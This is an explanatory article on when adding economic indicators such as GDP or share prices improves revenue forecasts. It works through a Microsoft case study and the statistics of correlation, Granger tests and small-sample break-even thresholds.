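# Adding economic indicators such as share prices or GDP to revenue forecasts: when they help and when they do not

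## Revenue series, economic indicators and the forecast to beat

Revenue forecasting means estimating a business's future sales from information available today. The most basic input is past revenue. A business can also use economic indicators, which are published data series about the economy or a market, such as gross domestic product (GDP, the total value of what an economy produces), a share-price index or the number of new cars registered each month. Forecasters call these indicators exogenous variables, a term for any model input other than past revenue.

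Suppose a finance team must forecast one segment's revenue, such as US sales of industrial equipment, for the next four quarters. It has 24 quarters of history and free access to FRED, a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis database with hundreds of thousands of economic series. Some of these series are surely related to demand for industrial equipment, but that alone is not a reason to add them to the forecast. Six years of figures may contain one downturn or none, and the team would have to estimate the effect of each added series from the same 24 quarters. A test at Microsoft found no gain from adding share prices and GDP, while some other firms report clear gains. The team can start with a forecast that uses no indicators, which gives it a baseline that any forecast with indicators has to beat.

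### Forecasting from revenue's own past

Most revenue series have a trend, a slow rise or fall over several years, and seasonality, a pattern that repeats every year, such as a strong fourth quarter. The remaining variation is irregular and comes from events such as a large order, a strike or a recession. A univariate forecast uses only past values of the series and essentially extends the trend and the seasonal pattern. The simplest version repeats the figure from the same quarter a year earlier. A more elaborate method is not worth running unless it can beat this forecast.

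Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the current level of revenue and corrects it whenever a new figure arrives:

new level = α × latest revenue + (1 − α) × old level

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.3, the old level is 100 and the latest revenue is 110, the new level is 103. Each update shrinks the weight on all earlier quarters, so their influence fades gradually. The Holt-Winters method also estimates the trend and each season's usual departure from the level, and updates both in the same way. The wider ETS (error, trend, seasonal) family has many variants, in which the trend may be absent, straight or slowly flattening, and the seasonal effect may be a fixed amount or a percentage. Software usually fits several variants and chooses between them using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

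ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) forecasts a series from its own past. It first replaces the figures with their changes, from one quarter to the next or from the same quarter a year earlier, until the series no longer drifts. It then predicts the next change as a weighted sum of recent changes and recent forecast errors. Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier leaves the team with only 20 of its 24 observations. Sagaert, Aghezzaf and colleagues (2017) were also short of data when they studied a supplier to a tyre manufacturer in *Tactical sales forecasting using a very large set of macroeconomic indicators*. They gave each season a fixed adjustment instead, to lose as few observations as possible.

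A forecast's horizon is the number of periods ahead it covers, and it should suit the decision the forecast supports. The tyre supplier needs figures for the next 12 months to plan labour, machine capacity and raw materials. The raw materials take four to six months to arrive, so a forecast for next month would come too late to change the order. The horizon also affects whether indicators are worth adding. Most economic series are published monthly or less often. Sagaert and colleagues consider this too slow for day-to-day operations but see a use for indicators in forecasts roughly three to twelve months ahead. Over that span, a sharp turn in the economy can disrupt the past pattern of revenue, and a univariate method cannot anticipate the turn.

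### Measuring the error

Two measures recur throughout forecasting. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average size of the error as a percentage of the actual value. Mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, and its square root is in the units of the series. They can disagree about which forecast is better, as in this invented case, in millions of dollars:

| Quarter | Actual revenue | Forecast A | Forecast B |
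|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 106 | 102 |
| 2 | 80 | 86 | 82 |
| 3 | 100 | 94 | 98 |
| 4 | 125 | 119 | 110 |

Over four quarters, forecast A misses by 6 every time, while forecast B misses by 2 in the first three and by 15 in the last. B has the lower mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), 4.6% against 6.1%, but A has the lower mean squared error, 36 against about 59 (square roots 6.0 and 7.7). Squaring gives the one large miss more weight, which suits a business that can absorb small errors but would suffer badly from a large one. MAPE is easier to explain and to compare across segments of different size, though it becomes meaningless when actual revenue is close to zero. The team should choose a measure before trying any indicator, so that it can't pick the one that makes the result look best.

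Adding an input to a least-squares regression never worsens its fit to the data used for fitting, even if the input is a column of random numbers. Only an out-of-sample test can show whether the input improves forecasts, and it must use periods that the team used neither to fit the model nor to choose its inputs. The usual design is a rolling origin, in which the team fits the model on quarters 1 to 16, forecasts quarter 17, then adds quarter 17 to the data, refits, forecasts quarter 18, and so on. With 24 quarters, this yields eight errors at a horizon of one quarter but only five at a horizon of four, so few that one lucky quarter can decide the comparison.

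*Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?* (Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues, 2025) compared British firms' predictions of their own turnover growth with what happened. The median miss was 5.8 percentage points one year ahead and 12.2 points two years ahead. Firms predicted GDP more accurately, with a median miss of 7.2 points averaged over the horizons, against 8.9 for turnover. The survey ran in July 2017, after the Brexit vote, and in November 2020, during the pandemic, so the misses would probably be smaller in calmer years. Even so, a firm's turnover varies more than GDP does, and much of the extra variation presumably comes from its own products, customers and rivals, which even a perfect GDP forecast would not help predict.

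Managers' predictions are a weak benchmark. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, found bias and predictable errors in firms' forecasts, especially among smaller firms. In randomised trials, using data better and rewarding accuracy improved forecasts modestly, but the gains had disappeared by later rounds of the survey. A model that includes an economic indicator might beat forecasts like these simply because it is systematic, so the fair comparison is with a well-fitted univariate forecast.

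### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists classify indicators by whether they usually turn before, with or after the economy as a whole. Leading indicators, such as building permits, new orders for capital goods and share prices, tend to turn early. Coincident indicators, such as GDP, industrial production and personal income, move with the economy. Unemployment is a lagging indicator because hiring tends to pick up two or three quarters after an upturn begins. The Conference Board, an American business research organisation, combines ten leading series into an index meant to anticipate US activity six to nine months ahead.

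A revenue forecaster has to redo this sorting, because whether an indicator is leading depends on the series being forecast. Here, a leading indicator is one that tends to move before revenue does. A company that fits out new office buildings may get its orders a year after the economy has turned, so GDP, usually a coincident indicator, could lead its revenue. An agency supplying temporary workers may lose business before GDP falls, so GDP would come too late to help predict the loss.

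Share prices are timelier than GDP but noisier. Statistical offices publish a first estimate of GDP some weeks after the quarter ends and revise it later. GDP also covers so much that a segment selling to hospitals may barely affect it or be affected by it. Share prices are available every trading day and reflect what investors expect of future profits, but they also move with interest rates and investors' mood, and they often fall without a recession. Any early information they contain about next year's demand for industrial equipment is therefore mixed with much else.

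### Granger's test of usefulness

An indicator that leads revenue and correlates well with it may still be useless for forecasting. If last quarter's revenue growth already reflects the upswing shown by the indicator, the univariate forecast includes that information and the indicator adds nothing. The economist Clive Granger formalized this idea in 1969. In his definition, one series "Granger-causes" another if the past of both together predicts the second better than its own past alone.

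The standard check has two steps. The team first regresses revenue growth on its own recent values:

gₜ = a + b₁gₜ₋₁ + … + b₄gₜ₋₄ + error

Then it adds recent values of the indicator's growth, x:

gₜ = a + b₁gₜ₋₁ + … + b₄gₜ₋₄ + c₁xₜ₋₁ + … + c₄xₜ₋₄ + error

The team then uses a statistical test, the F-test, to check whether the c coefficients together reduce the error by more than chance would. If they do not, the team has no evidence that the indicator is useful. Sagaert and colleagues also recommend choosing past revenue over an outside series that holds similar information, because past revenue costs nothing to collect.

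With only 24 quarters of data, the test is weak. The team has 23 quarterly growth rates, and the four lags use up the first four, which leaves 19 observations to estimate nine coefficients. The test could easily miss a useful indicator and will sometimes pass a useless one. The F-test also measures fit to the same data used to estimate the coefficients. The rolling-origin comparison, run once with the indicator and once without, is the version of Granger's idea that matters to a forecaster.

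"Causality" is a misleading word here. If a cut in interest rates raises building permits after two quarters and furniture sales after four, permits will help predict furniture sales without causing them. Permits remain useful for forecasting as long as interest rates keep driving both.

### Why growing series seem related

Correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, is nearly useless for finding indicators when computed on raw figures, though it is often the first thing a team computes. In the following example, revenue grows by 4% and 2% in alternate quarters. An unrelated index repeats a cycle of 3% growth for two quarters, then 1% for two quarters.

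| Quarter | Revenue | Revenue growth | Index | Index growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | | 100.0 | |
| 1 | 104.0 | 4% | 103.0 | 3% |
| 2 | 106.1 | 2% | 106.1 | 3% |
| 3 | 110.3 | 4% | 107.2 | 1% |
| 4 | 112.5 | 2% | 108.2 | 1% |
| 5 | 117.0 | 4% | 111.5 | 3% |
| 6 | 119.4 | 2% | 114.8 | 3% |
| 7 | 124.1 | 4% | 116.0 | 1% |
| 8 | 126.6 | 2% | 117.1 | 1% |

The index and the segment's revenue have a correlation of 0.99 in levels but exactly zero in growth rates, so knowing that the index had a good quarter does not help predict whether revenue did. The levels are highly correlated because correlation measures whether two series are above their averages at the same time, and any two series that grow steadily are both below average early on and above it later. The number of churches in a growing city would appear to predict the segment's revenue just as well. Even series that wander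 without a steady trend often look related when they are not.

Comparing growth rates removes the common upward trend, but seasonality can still make two series look related. Two businesses that both peak before Christmas will show similar quarterly growth for that reason alone. Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, or using seasonally adjusted figures, removes most of this effect.

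### What companies do

Surveys suggest that interest in leading indicators is old and fairly widespread. Sagaert and colleagues summarise three surveys. Leading indicators were used by 38% of industrial firms in a survey published in 1987 and 44% in one from 2001, in both cases mostly for long-range strategic forecasts. In a 2003 survey, 56% of companies considered them important for their forecasts. None of the surveys recorded how many indicators a firm looked at or whether it put them into a statistical model.

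The models themselves appear to use indicators much less. Weller and Crone (2012) surveyed 200 manufacturers for *Supply Chain Forecasting* and found that univariate methods produced 82.1% of their statistical forecasts. Forecasters mostly added other information through judgement. In *Incorporating Leading Indicators into Sales Forecasts*, Kourentzes and Sagaert (2018) say that using leading indicators in business forecasting is "relatively rare", partly because traditional time-series methods do not readily accept outside variables.

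A more recent survey also found that more companies use economic data than have identified the series that lead their own business. Das (2022), in *Business Planning and Forecasting*, reports that 52% of 126 respondents at American brands, retailers and manufacturers used external economic data in planning. Only 12% of those users, about eight respondents, had leading indicators specific to their business. Prevedere, which sells forecasting software, sponsored the survey, so the 52% deserves some caution. Statistical tools of any sort remain uncommon in finance departments. In FP&Trends' *From Ambition to Execution* (2025), a survey of 459 finance professionals, 45% relied mainly on spreadsheets for planning and 8% used machine learning or predictive analytics in forecasting.

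When a firm says it uses economic indicators, it often means that someone reads them and adjusts the forecast by hand. This may make the forecast worse. Sagaert and colleagues cite research from 2011 in which people given extra information, such as leading indicators, used it inefficiently and their forecasts became less accurate.

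## A test at Microsoft with share prices and GDP

Around 2015, people still made most of Microsoft's revenue forecasts by hand. *Microsoft Finance Digital Transformation*, a 2022 Microsoft presentation, describes how more than 100 analysts built spreadsheet models before the end of each quarter and managers then spent one or two weeks adjusting the results. In 2015 the chief financial officer borrowed data scientists from the company's cloud division to see whether machine learning could do better. Tokic (2024), a forecaster in the finance department, reports in *Microsoft Finance ML Forecasting Journey* that the data scientists' worldwide forecasts missed by about 1% to 2% on average, compared with 2% to 4% for the manual ones.

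Gajewar and Bansal (2017), in *Revenue Forecasting for Enterprise Products*, describe three models they built for the same department. The third adds share prices or GDP to the second, and its forecasts were mostly worse than the second's.

### The data and the three models

Gajewar and Bansal used Microsoft's quarterly revenue from enterprise products, by region, for fiscal years 2009 to 2015. The data run from July 2008, shortly before the worst of the financial crisis, to June 2015. The authors fitted the forest models on the first six years and kept fiscal 2015 for an out-of-sample test. The figures are confidential, so the paper gives the regions dummy names and reports almost every error as a percentage of another error.

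The first model uses only past revenue. It makes three forecasts from the latest 14 quarters, using ARIMA, exponential smoothing (ETS) and STL. The STL method separates the seasonal pattern from the rest of the series and forecasts each part separately. The model also averages the three forecasts. It then keeps whichever of the four had the lowest MAPE over the last four quarters, on the assumption that the recent best will do well next quarter.

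The second model is a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past cases into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether revenue a year earlier exceeded a certain amount. Its forecast for a new case is the average outcome of the group that the case falls into. Each tree uses a random sample of the past cases and random selections of the inputs.

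The forest's inputs are the ARIMA, ETS and STL forecasts (this time made from 16 quarters of history), their average, revenue in up to eight earlier quarters, the region and the horizon. Gajewar and Bansal trained one forest on all regions because separate forests for each region gave a larger worldwide error.

One quarter ahead, the forest's worldwide error was 11% lower than the first model's, but results varied far more by region. The error fell by 38% in the largest region, which brings in about 44% of revenue, and rose by 94% and 167% in two regions that together bring in less than 10%. The authors had not yet added any economic data, so a similar swing after adding an indicator would be little evidence of the indicator's effect.

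The third model gives the forest one more input, the year-over-year growth of an indicator for each region. The authors built one version with national share prices and another with GDP at current prices, which is not adjusted for inflation. Because they used growth rates, they did not have to convert currencies.

### Indicator values for the test year

To forecast revenue four quarters ahead, the third model needs the indicator's growth in that future quarter, which is unknown on the forecast date. Gajewar and Bansal therefore forecast each indicator with ARIMA and used those forecasts as inputs for fiscal 2015. They describe this step only for the test year, so they apparently trained the forest on the indicators' actual values. If so, they fitted it to the relation between revenue and actual GDP growth but tested it with forecasts of GDP growth, and the errors in those forecasts carried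 over into the revenue forecast.

A business forecasting its own revenue has the same problem, so this part of the test is realistic, but it makes the result harder to interpret. The third model could have done badly because Microsoft's revenue has little to do with share prices and GDP, or because the ARIMA forecasts of share prices and GDP were poor. A second run with the actual values for fiscal 2015 would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the authors do not report one.

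They also do not mention a version that used earlier values of an indicator, such as share prices from two quarters before the revenue being forecast. The study therefore did not directly test share prices as a leading indicator.

### The results

The table gives the change in accuracy after adding each indicator to the random forest. A positive figure means the error was smaller with the indicator than without it, and −100% would mean that the error doubled.

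| Revenue forecast | Indicator added | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | Share prices | −9% | −31% | −6% | −142% |
| Worldwide | GDP | +6% | +8% | −51% | −51% |
| Largest region | Share prices | −52% | −35% | −63% | −13% |
| Largest region | GDP | −30% | −20% | −27% | +1% |

Thirteen of the 16 figures are negative, but the figures are far from independent, because they all come from the same four quarters and the largest region makes up nearly half of the worldwide total. Gajewar and Bansal say that other regions behaved similarly but do not give figures for them.

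The two gains for worldwide revenue, from GDP at one and two quarters ahead, look doubtful because GDP made the forecasts for the largest region 30% and 20% worse at the same horizons. If other regions behaved similarly, the worldwide gain probably came from regional errors that happened to cancel. A gain of 6% could also come from the forest's random draws, which make two forests trained on the same data give slightly different forecasts. The authors do not mention repeating the comparison with new draws.

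### How large the errors were

The percentages in the table are relative to errors that were already small. Gajewar and Bansal disclose that the forest without indicators had a worldwide error below 3.5% at every horizon. They also report that its errors two, three and four quarters ahead were 54%, 53% and 77% lower than its error one quarter ahead. These figures are enough to work out upper limits for all the worldwide errors, as percentages of revenue:

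| Horizon | Forecasts in the test | No indicator | With share prices | With GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4 | 3.5% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| 2 quarters | 3 | 1.6% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| 3 quarters | 2 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| 4 quarters | 1 | 0.8% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

In the study's worst result, −142% for share prices four quarters ahead, the average error therefore grew from at most 0.8% of revenue to at most 2.0%. For a business with revenue of $1 billion a quarter, that would be an increase from at most about $8 million to at most about $20 million. Even the larger error is a smaller share of revenue than the average error of the forest without indicators one quarter ahead.

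The forest did better four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead, which is odd because forecasts normally get worse as the horizon grows. This is probably because there were fewer forecasts at the longer horizon. The one-quarter figure averages the errors for all four quarters of fiscal 2015, while the four-quarter figure is the error of a single forecast, made at the end of fiscal 2014 for the last quarter of fiscal 2015. That forecast happened to be very close to actual revenue, so almost any change to the model, even one that improved it in general, would have made that forecast less accurate.

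Later figures from Microsoft show how much forecast errors can vary from quarter to quarter. In three successive quarters of fiscal 2016, Microsoft reported errors of 0.5%, 3.3% and 0.8% for its machine-learning forecasts. The second error is more than six times the first, whereas adding share prices multiplied the four-quarter error in the 2017 study by about 2.4. One quarter's result therefore isn't enough to distinguish an indicator's effect from chance.

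The authors also had little data from which to estimate an indicator's effect. Each training case needed 16 quarters of history for its inputs. If that history began in fiscal 2009, the earliest possible training target was revenue for the first quarter of fiscal 2013. This would leave eight training quarters per region for forecasts one quarter ahead and five for forecasts four quarters ahead, none of them from the financial crisis. Pooling the regions adds cases, but share prices in different countries tend to rise and fall together, so the extra cases add less information about share prices than the same number of independent cases would.

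The indicators had little chance to be useful in the test year, because the US economy was expanding throughout fiscal 2015 and there was no US downturn to anticipate. The baseline was also hard to improve on. Tokic (2024), in *FAQ on Machine Learning Forecasting*, calls a MAPE below 5% good and below 3% great for monthly, quarterly or annual data, and says that each further percentage point is harder to remove than the last. A company whose univariate forecast is off by 15% may have more to gain from an indicator, provided the economy causes the errors.

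The results are reasonable evidence that share prices and GDP, used in this way, did not improve Microsoft's revenue forecasts in fiscal 2015. The evidence that they made the forecasts worse is much weaker. The study does not rule out a gain from a more specific indicator, from earlier values of the same indicators, or in a year with a recession.

### Weak correlation as an explanation

Gajewar and Bansal attribute the lack of improvement to a weak correlation between the two indicators and quarterly revenue over fiscal 2009 to 2015. This is plausible, since a correlation has to be fairly strong before it reduces forecast errors noticeably. But they don't report the correlation coefficient, so readers can't judge how weak it was.

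They also do not say whether they compared levels or growth rates, which could change the answer. If they compared the level of revenue with annual GDP growth, the correlation could be weak even for a company that follows the economy closely, because much of the quarterly variation in revenue is seasonal and annual GDP growth has no seasonal pattern. A simple correlation is also no substitute for Granger's test.

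Weak correlation also explains only part of the results in the table. An irrelevant input should leave a good forecast roughly unchanged or slightly worse. It can reduce accuracy in a random forest because each split in a tree is chosen from a random selection of the inputs, so some splits will use share prices when past revenue would have been a better guide. An increase of 142% is more likely a result of testing only one forecast, perhaps made worse by errors in the forecast share prices.

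There is reason to expect only a weak relation between economic indicators and Microsoft's revenue in the same quarter, because companies often buy enterprise software under contracts that last several years. A customer hit by a downturn may keep paying until its contract ends and only then buy less, so the effect on Microsoft's revenue would be spread over many quarters.

### What Microsoft's forecasters did next

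Microsoft's finance department was already using the machine-learning forecasts when the paper appeared. Gajewar and Bansal report that for three quarters of fiscal 2016 their worldwide forecasts had errors 53%, 10% and 90% lower than those of the experts' forecasts. They planned to try more relevant data next, such as sales plans.

*Secure and Automated Enterprise Revenue Forecasting* (2018), by Barker, Gajewar and colleagues, describes a system that forecast all of Microsoft's revenue, around $85 billion in 2016, for about 30 products. According to the paper, the system can combine past revenue with macroeconomic factors, product launches, social data and the sales pipeline (the deals that salespeople are currently pursuing). Every input must have been known on the forecast date. Future values are allowed only if the company already knows them, as a retailer knows next month's sale price.

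The system's forecasts were more accurate than the manual ones about 70% of the time for Microsoft's three reporting segments. Barker and colleagues do not report a comparison of results with and without outside data, so the improvement is not evidence that macroeconomic factors helped. It could have come entirely from better use of past revenue or from the sales pipeline.

Microsoft's forecasters reported large gains from the company's own data. In an abstract in the International Symposium on Forecasting's *Conference Proceedings* (2018), Gajewar described forecasting about 30 products separately in each of 13 regions and adding up the results, which improved worldwide accuracy by about 30% compared with forecasting each region as a whole. She mentions no economic indicators. In the same proceedings, Microsoft researchers Chen, Li and Katircioglu reported that adding more predictors made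 their forecasts of demand for cloud computing less accurate and more variable. Their predictors included past demand, numbers of user accounts and customers' regions, so too many inputs can be a problem even when they come from inside the company.

Koenecke and Gajewar (2019), in *Curriculum Learning in Deep Neural Networks for Financial Forecasting*, trained neural networks on about 6,000 Microsoft revenue series, one for each combination of business segment, region and product. The best network used past revenue, labels for the segment, region and product, and estimates of the seasonal pattern, but no economic indicators. Its worldwide error was 27% lower than that of the system Microsoft was using at the time, and its revenue-weighted average error across segments was 30% lower.

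With past revenue alone, the network's worldwide error was 2% lower than the existing system's. Adding the labels increased the improvement to 18%. When Koenecke and Gajewar then adjusted for seasonality, the worldwide forecast became 5% worse than the existing system's, although the segment forecasts improved. They then trained the network on easier series before harder ones, which produced the 27% gain. They averaged 30 runs of each network to reduce the effect of random starting values, a precaution that Gajewar and Bansal do not mention taking. The test covered only four quarters, so the exact size of these gains is uncertain too.

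Economic indicators returned as an option in Finn, a forecasting tool that finance employees can use without writing code. Tokic launched it inside Microsoft in 2019. The finance department later rebuilt it with the company's Chief Economist team and released the code as a free package called finnts. Microsoft's page for the package lists more than 25 models and automatic selection of inputs. Users can also add their own external data series.

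Finn handles these series differently from the 2017 model. According to *External Regressors*, the finnts package's guide to outside inputs, Finn uses only past values of an indicator if the user doesn't have its future values. In the guide's example, Finn uses only past values of GDP, but both past and future values for holidays and the sales pipeline. Gajewar and Bansal forecast their indicators with ARIMA and used the results to forecast revenue. The guide advises against this because it adds uncertainty.

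In his FAQ, Tokic recommends outside data as a good way to improve accuracy and to learn which outside forces affect a business, but he gives no figures. Microsoft's more recent *GitHub Copilot Forecasting Model* describes a separate tool that forecasts more than 15 products, most of them with about 98% accuracy. The description mentions macroeconomic factors as a source of uncertainty but lists no economic indicators among the model's inputs.

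Finn now includes an AI agent that automates the search for inputs. Tokic (2025) explains in *Finn Forecasting AI Agent Launch* that the agent checks which variables correlate most with the series being forecast, chooses a combination of inputs and models, and tests it on past periods. It then tries other combinations until it reaches a target MAPE, uses up its allowed attempts or can't suggest another combination. A finance team can therefore try GDP or share prices with little effort, but the best of many attempts on the same past periods will tend to look more accurate than it is. Tokic does not report how often economic indicators end up in the final forecasts or how much accuracy they add.

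## How much accuracy a correlation can buy

An indicator that has a correlation of 0.3 with revenue can reduce the typical forecast error by less than 5% at best, and much of that gain disappears when the history is short. The team forecasting industrial equipment sales has 24 quarters of revenue. Before it downloads any indicator data, it can work out both the largest possible gain and how much of that gain it would lose because of the short history. Suppose its univariate forecast has a root mean squared error of 5% of revenue, or $5 million on quarterly revenue of $100 million.

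### The largest possible gain

The correlation that matters is the partial correlation, r, between the indicator and revenue growth after the team removes from both what revenue's own past explains. To compute it, the team regresses revenue growth on its own past values and keeps the residuals, the parts of growth that the regression did not predict. It then regresses the indicator on the same past values of revenue growth and calculates r as the correlation between the two sets of residuals.

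Call the revenue residual e and the indicator residual u. The best straight-line prediction of e from u is bu, which leaves an error v:

e = bu + v

Least squares picks the b that makes u and v uncorrelated, so the variance of e, written s², is the variance of bu plus the variance of v. The first part is a share r² of the total. The error variance that remains is therefore

s²(1 − r²)

and the root mean squared error falls from s to s√(1 − r²). A correlation of −0.3 is as useful as one of 0.3.

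| Partial correlation | Largest fall in root mean squared error | A 5% error becomes, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 4.97% |
| 0.2 | 2.0% | 4.90% |
| 0.3 | 4.6% | 4.77% |
| 0.4 | 8.3% | 4.58% |
| 0.5 | 13.4% | 4.33% |
| 0.7 | 28.6% | 3.57% |

Because the formula squares r, weak correlations reduce the error very little. Cutting the error by 10% requires a partial correlation of about 0.44, and halving it requires 0.87. If the errors roughly follow a normal distribution, MAPE falls by about the same percentage as the root mean squared error.

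Wuensch (2013), in *Multiple R2 and Partial Correlation/Regression Coefficients*, works through the calculation with student surveys from 50 university courses. He first predicts each course's overall rating from exam quality, the instructor's knowledge, expected grades and enrolment. Adding the instructor's teaching skill explains 43% of the remaining variance, a partial correlation of 0.65, but shrinks the typical residual by only 24%.

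The formula gives an upper limit because it treats b as known. It also assumes that the team has the indicator's value on the forecast date and that the relation is linear and will not change. When the univariate forecast is poor, an indicator can appear to exceed this limit, because it may reflect information in past revenue that is missing from the forecast.

### High correlations that add nothing

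The ordinary correlation between an indicator and revenue can be far higher than the partial correlation. If z is last quarter's revenue growth, the partial correlation between indicator x and revenue growth y is

r = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

where r_xy is the ordinary correlation between x and y, and so on. Suppose the team uses year-over-year growth rates. In adjacent quarters, these rates have three of their four quarterly changes in common, so revenue growth is strongly correlated with its own previous value, say at 0.80. Last quarter's growth in machinery orders has a correlation of 0.70 with this quarter's revenue growth and 0.85 with last quarter's. The partial correlation is then only 0.06. The team might expect a correlation of 0.70 to reduce its error by 29%, but the most it can gain is 0.2%, because last quarter's revenue already contains nearly everything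 that machinery orders could add.

The same is true of Wuensch's course data. Exam quality has a correlation of about 0.60 with the overall rating but a partial correlation of only 0.12, because courses with good exams also tend to do well on the other measures.

Galit Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) describes a similar finding from the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how users would rate films. The winning group tried adding facts about each film, such as its actors and director. These clearly had some bearing on ratings, but they did not improve models already well tuned to past ratings. Presumably a user's past ratings already reflected a liking for certain actors.

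### The cost of estimating the coefficient

The team doesn't know b and has to estimate it from n quarters. The variance of the estimate is roughly the variance of v divided by n times the variance of u. When the team multiplies a new value of u by a slightly wrong coefficient, it adds, on average, 1/n of the variance of v to its squared error. The error variance with the indicator is therefore about

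s²(1 − r²)(1 + 1/n)

This is below s² only if

r² > 1/(n + 1)

With 24 quarters, an indicator reduces the expected error only if r² exceeds 1/25, so r must exceed 0.2. An indicator with a partial correlation of exactly 0.2 would lower the team's error from 5% to 4.90% if the team knew b, but estimating b would raise it back to 5%. At r = 0.3, the error would be 4.87%, compared with 4.77% if b were known. A worthless indicator would raise the error to about 5.10%.

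The threshold falls slowly with more data. It is 0.13 with 60 quarters (15 years) and 0.09 with 120 monthly observations, if each month adds new information.

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, reach almost the same rule by asking when a forecaster should leave out a variable that affects the outcome. They compare a model containing a constant and two variables with one that omits the second variable. Estimation multiplies the larger model's error variance by 1 + 3/T, where T is the number of observations, and the smaller model's by 1 + 2/T. But the smaller model starts from a larger variance, because its errors include the effect of the missing variable. The larger model forecasts better if the second variable's true coefficient is more than about one standard error from zero, or equivalently if r² is above about 1/(T + 1). Their derivation assumes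 a stable relation and known future values of both variables.

Clark and McCracken (2012), in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons*, give an even simpler case, in which one forecast is always zero and the other is the average of the past T values. If the true mean is μ and the variance around it is σ², the two are equally accurate when μ² = σ²/T. For quarterly growth with a standard deviation of 5% and 24 quarters of data, the threshold is a mean of about 1% a quarter. A forecaster whose segment's true mean growth is 0.8% a quarter would therefore do slightly better, on average, to predict no growth than to use the average of the past six years.

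So a real relation can be too weak to be worth estimating. Shmueli lists the conditions that favour leaving a variable out: noisy data, a small true effect, strong correlation with the other inputs, and a small sample or a variable that has moved little. For example, if an interest rate barely changed during the team's six years of data, those years contain little information about how a large change would affect sales.

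The figure of 1/n for the added error is slightly too low for small samples. It would be right if the indicator's future values had the same spread as those in the sample, but a short sample may not reflect that spread well. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) shows that with p normally distributed inputs and independent observations, the exact factor is 1 + p/(n − p − 1). For one indicator and 24 quarters, the added error is 1/22 instead of 1/24, which raises the break-even correlation from 0.20 to 0.21. In the paper's simulations, the added error was considerably higher than the formula predicts when the inputs had frequent extreme values. Economic indicators can also have extreme values, as in 2008 and 2020.

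An indicator can also need a much higher correlation to improve forecasts a year ahead. Consecutive four-quarter growth rates overlap, so 24 quarters may carry little more information than six separate years. With six independent observations, the break-even correlation would be about 0.38.

### Adding several indicators

With k indicators, the relevant measure is their joint R², the share of the univariate forecast's error variance that they would explain together if the team knew their true coefficients. Each coefficient adds about 1/n to the cost, so the indicators help only if

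R² > k/(n + k)

Rosset and Tibshirani's exact factor gives a stricter threshold, k/(n − 1). For the team's 24 quarters, the results are as follows, with the last column also based on the exact factor:

| Number of indicators | Approximate break-even R² | Exact break-even R² | A 5% error becomes, if all are worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 5.11% |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 5.23% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 5.65% |
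| 10 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 6.65% |

Suppose the team adds five indicators, each with a partial correlation of 0.2. If the indicators are unrelated to one another, their joint R² is 5 × 0.04, or 0.20. That is above the approximate threshold but below the exact one, so the error rises slightly, to 5.06%.

Economic indicators are usually correlated, since most of them rise and fall with the same business cycle. If each pair of the five has a correlation of 0.5, their joint R² is only 0.07, because they largely repeat the same information. The team still has to estimate five coefficients, and its error rises to 5.46%.

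Each past value of an indicator also counts as a separate addition. The Granger regression described earlier adds four past values to a model that already has five coefficients, with only 19 observations. Counting all nine coefficients, the four additions would have to explain about 31% of the remaining variance to improve the forecast. That is a joint correlation of 0.55, which is high for a single economic series.

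### Measuring the correlation from 24 quarters

The thresholds above apply to the true partial correlation, but the team can only estimate that correlation from its own sample. If the true correlation is zero, the estimate has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 1), or 0.21 with 24 quarters. This equals the exact break-even correlation, so a worthless indicator will often seem barely worth including.

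A correlation measured on 24 observations must exceed 0.404 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, according to UConn's *r Critical Value Table*. A partial correlation must be higher, because the team has also used data to remove the effect of past revenue. With 19 growth rates, and the effect of four past values removed, the threshold is 0.51.

Suppose the team measures a correlation of 0.30 from six years of data. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.63, which is too wide to tell whether the indicator would leave the forecast error unchanged or reduce it by as much as 22%.

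Collecting enough data to detect a correlation is often impractical. *Unbiased distance correlation with sample-size-aware confidence bounds for comparative omics network analysis*, a paper on biological data, gives the standard calculation of how many observations are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation at the 5% significance level. For a correlation of 0.2, it gives about 194 observations, or more than 48 years of quarterly revenue. The same formula gives 85 quarters for a correlation of 0.3 and 29 for 0.5.

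Significance tests on small samples also exaggerate the correlations that pass. With 24 observations, an indicator with a true correlation of 0.2 can pass the 5% test only if its measured correlation is at least twice that. The team would then expect a gain of 8% or more from an indicator that only breaks even. *Using Simulations to Explore Sampling Distributions* describes the same problem in neuroscience, where researchers reported implausibly strong correlations between brain activity and behaviour, possibly because their samples were so small that only extreme estimates could reach significance.

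For a single indicator chosen in advance, however, the 5% test is stricter than necessary. It limits the risk of finding a relation where none exists, whereas the team wants the smaller forecast error. Castle and colleagues suggest a significance level of about 16% instead. They reason that the square of the t-statistic, which is the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error, averages 1 for a variable unrelated to revenue and 2 for one whose inclusion leaves the expected forecast error unchanged. Keeping a variable when the square exceeds 2 corresponds to a 16% test. With 24 quarters, the measured correlation then has to exceed about 0.29 instead of 0.40. The Akaike information criterion, a score that software often uses to choose between models, applies the same threshold when two models differ by one coefficient.

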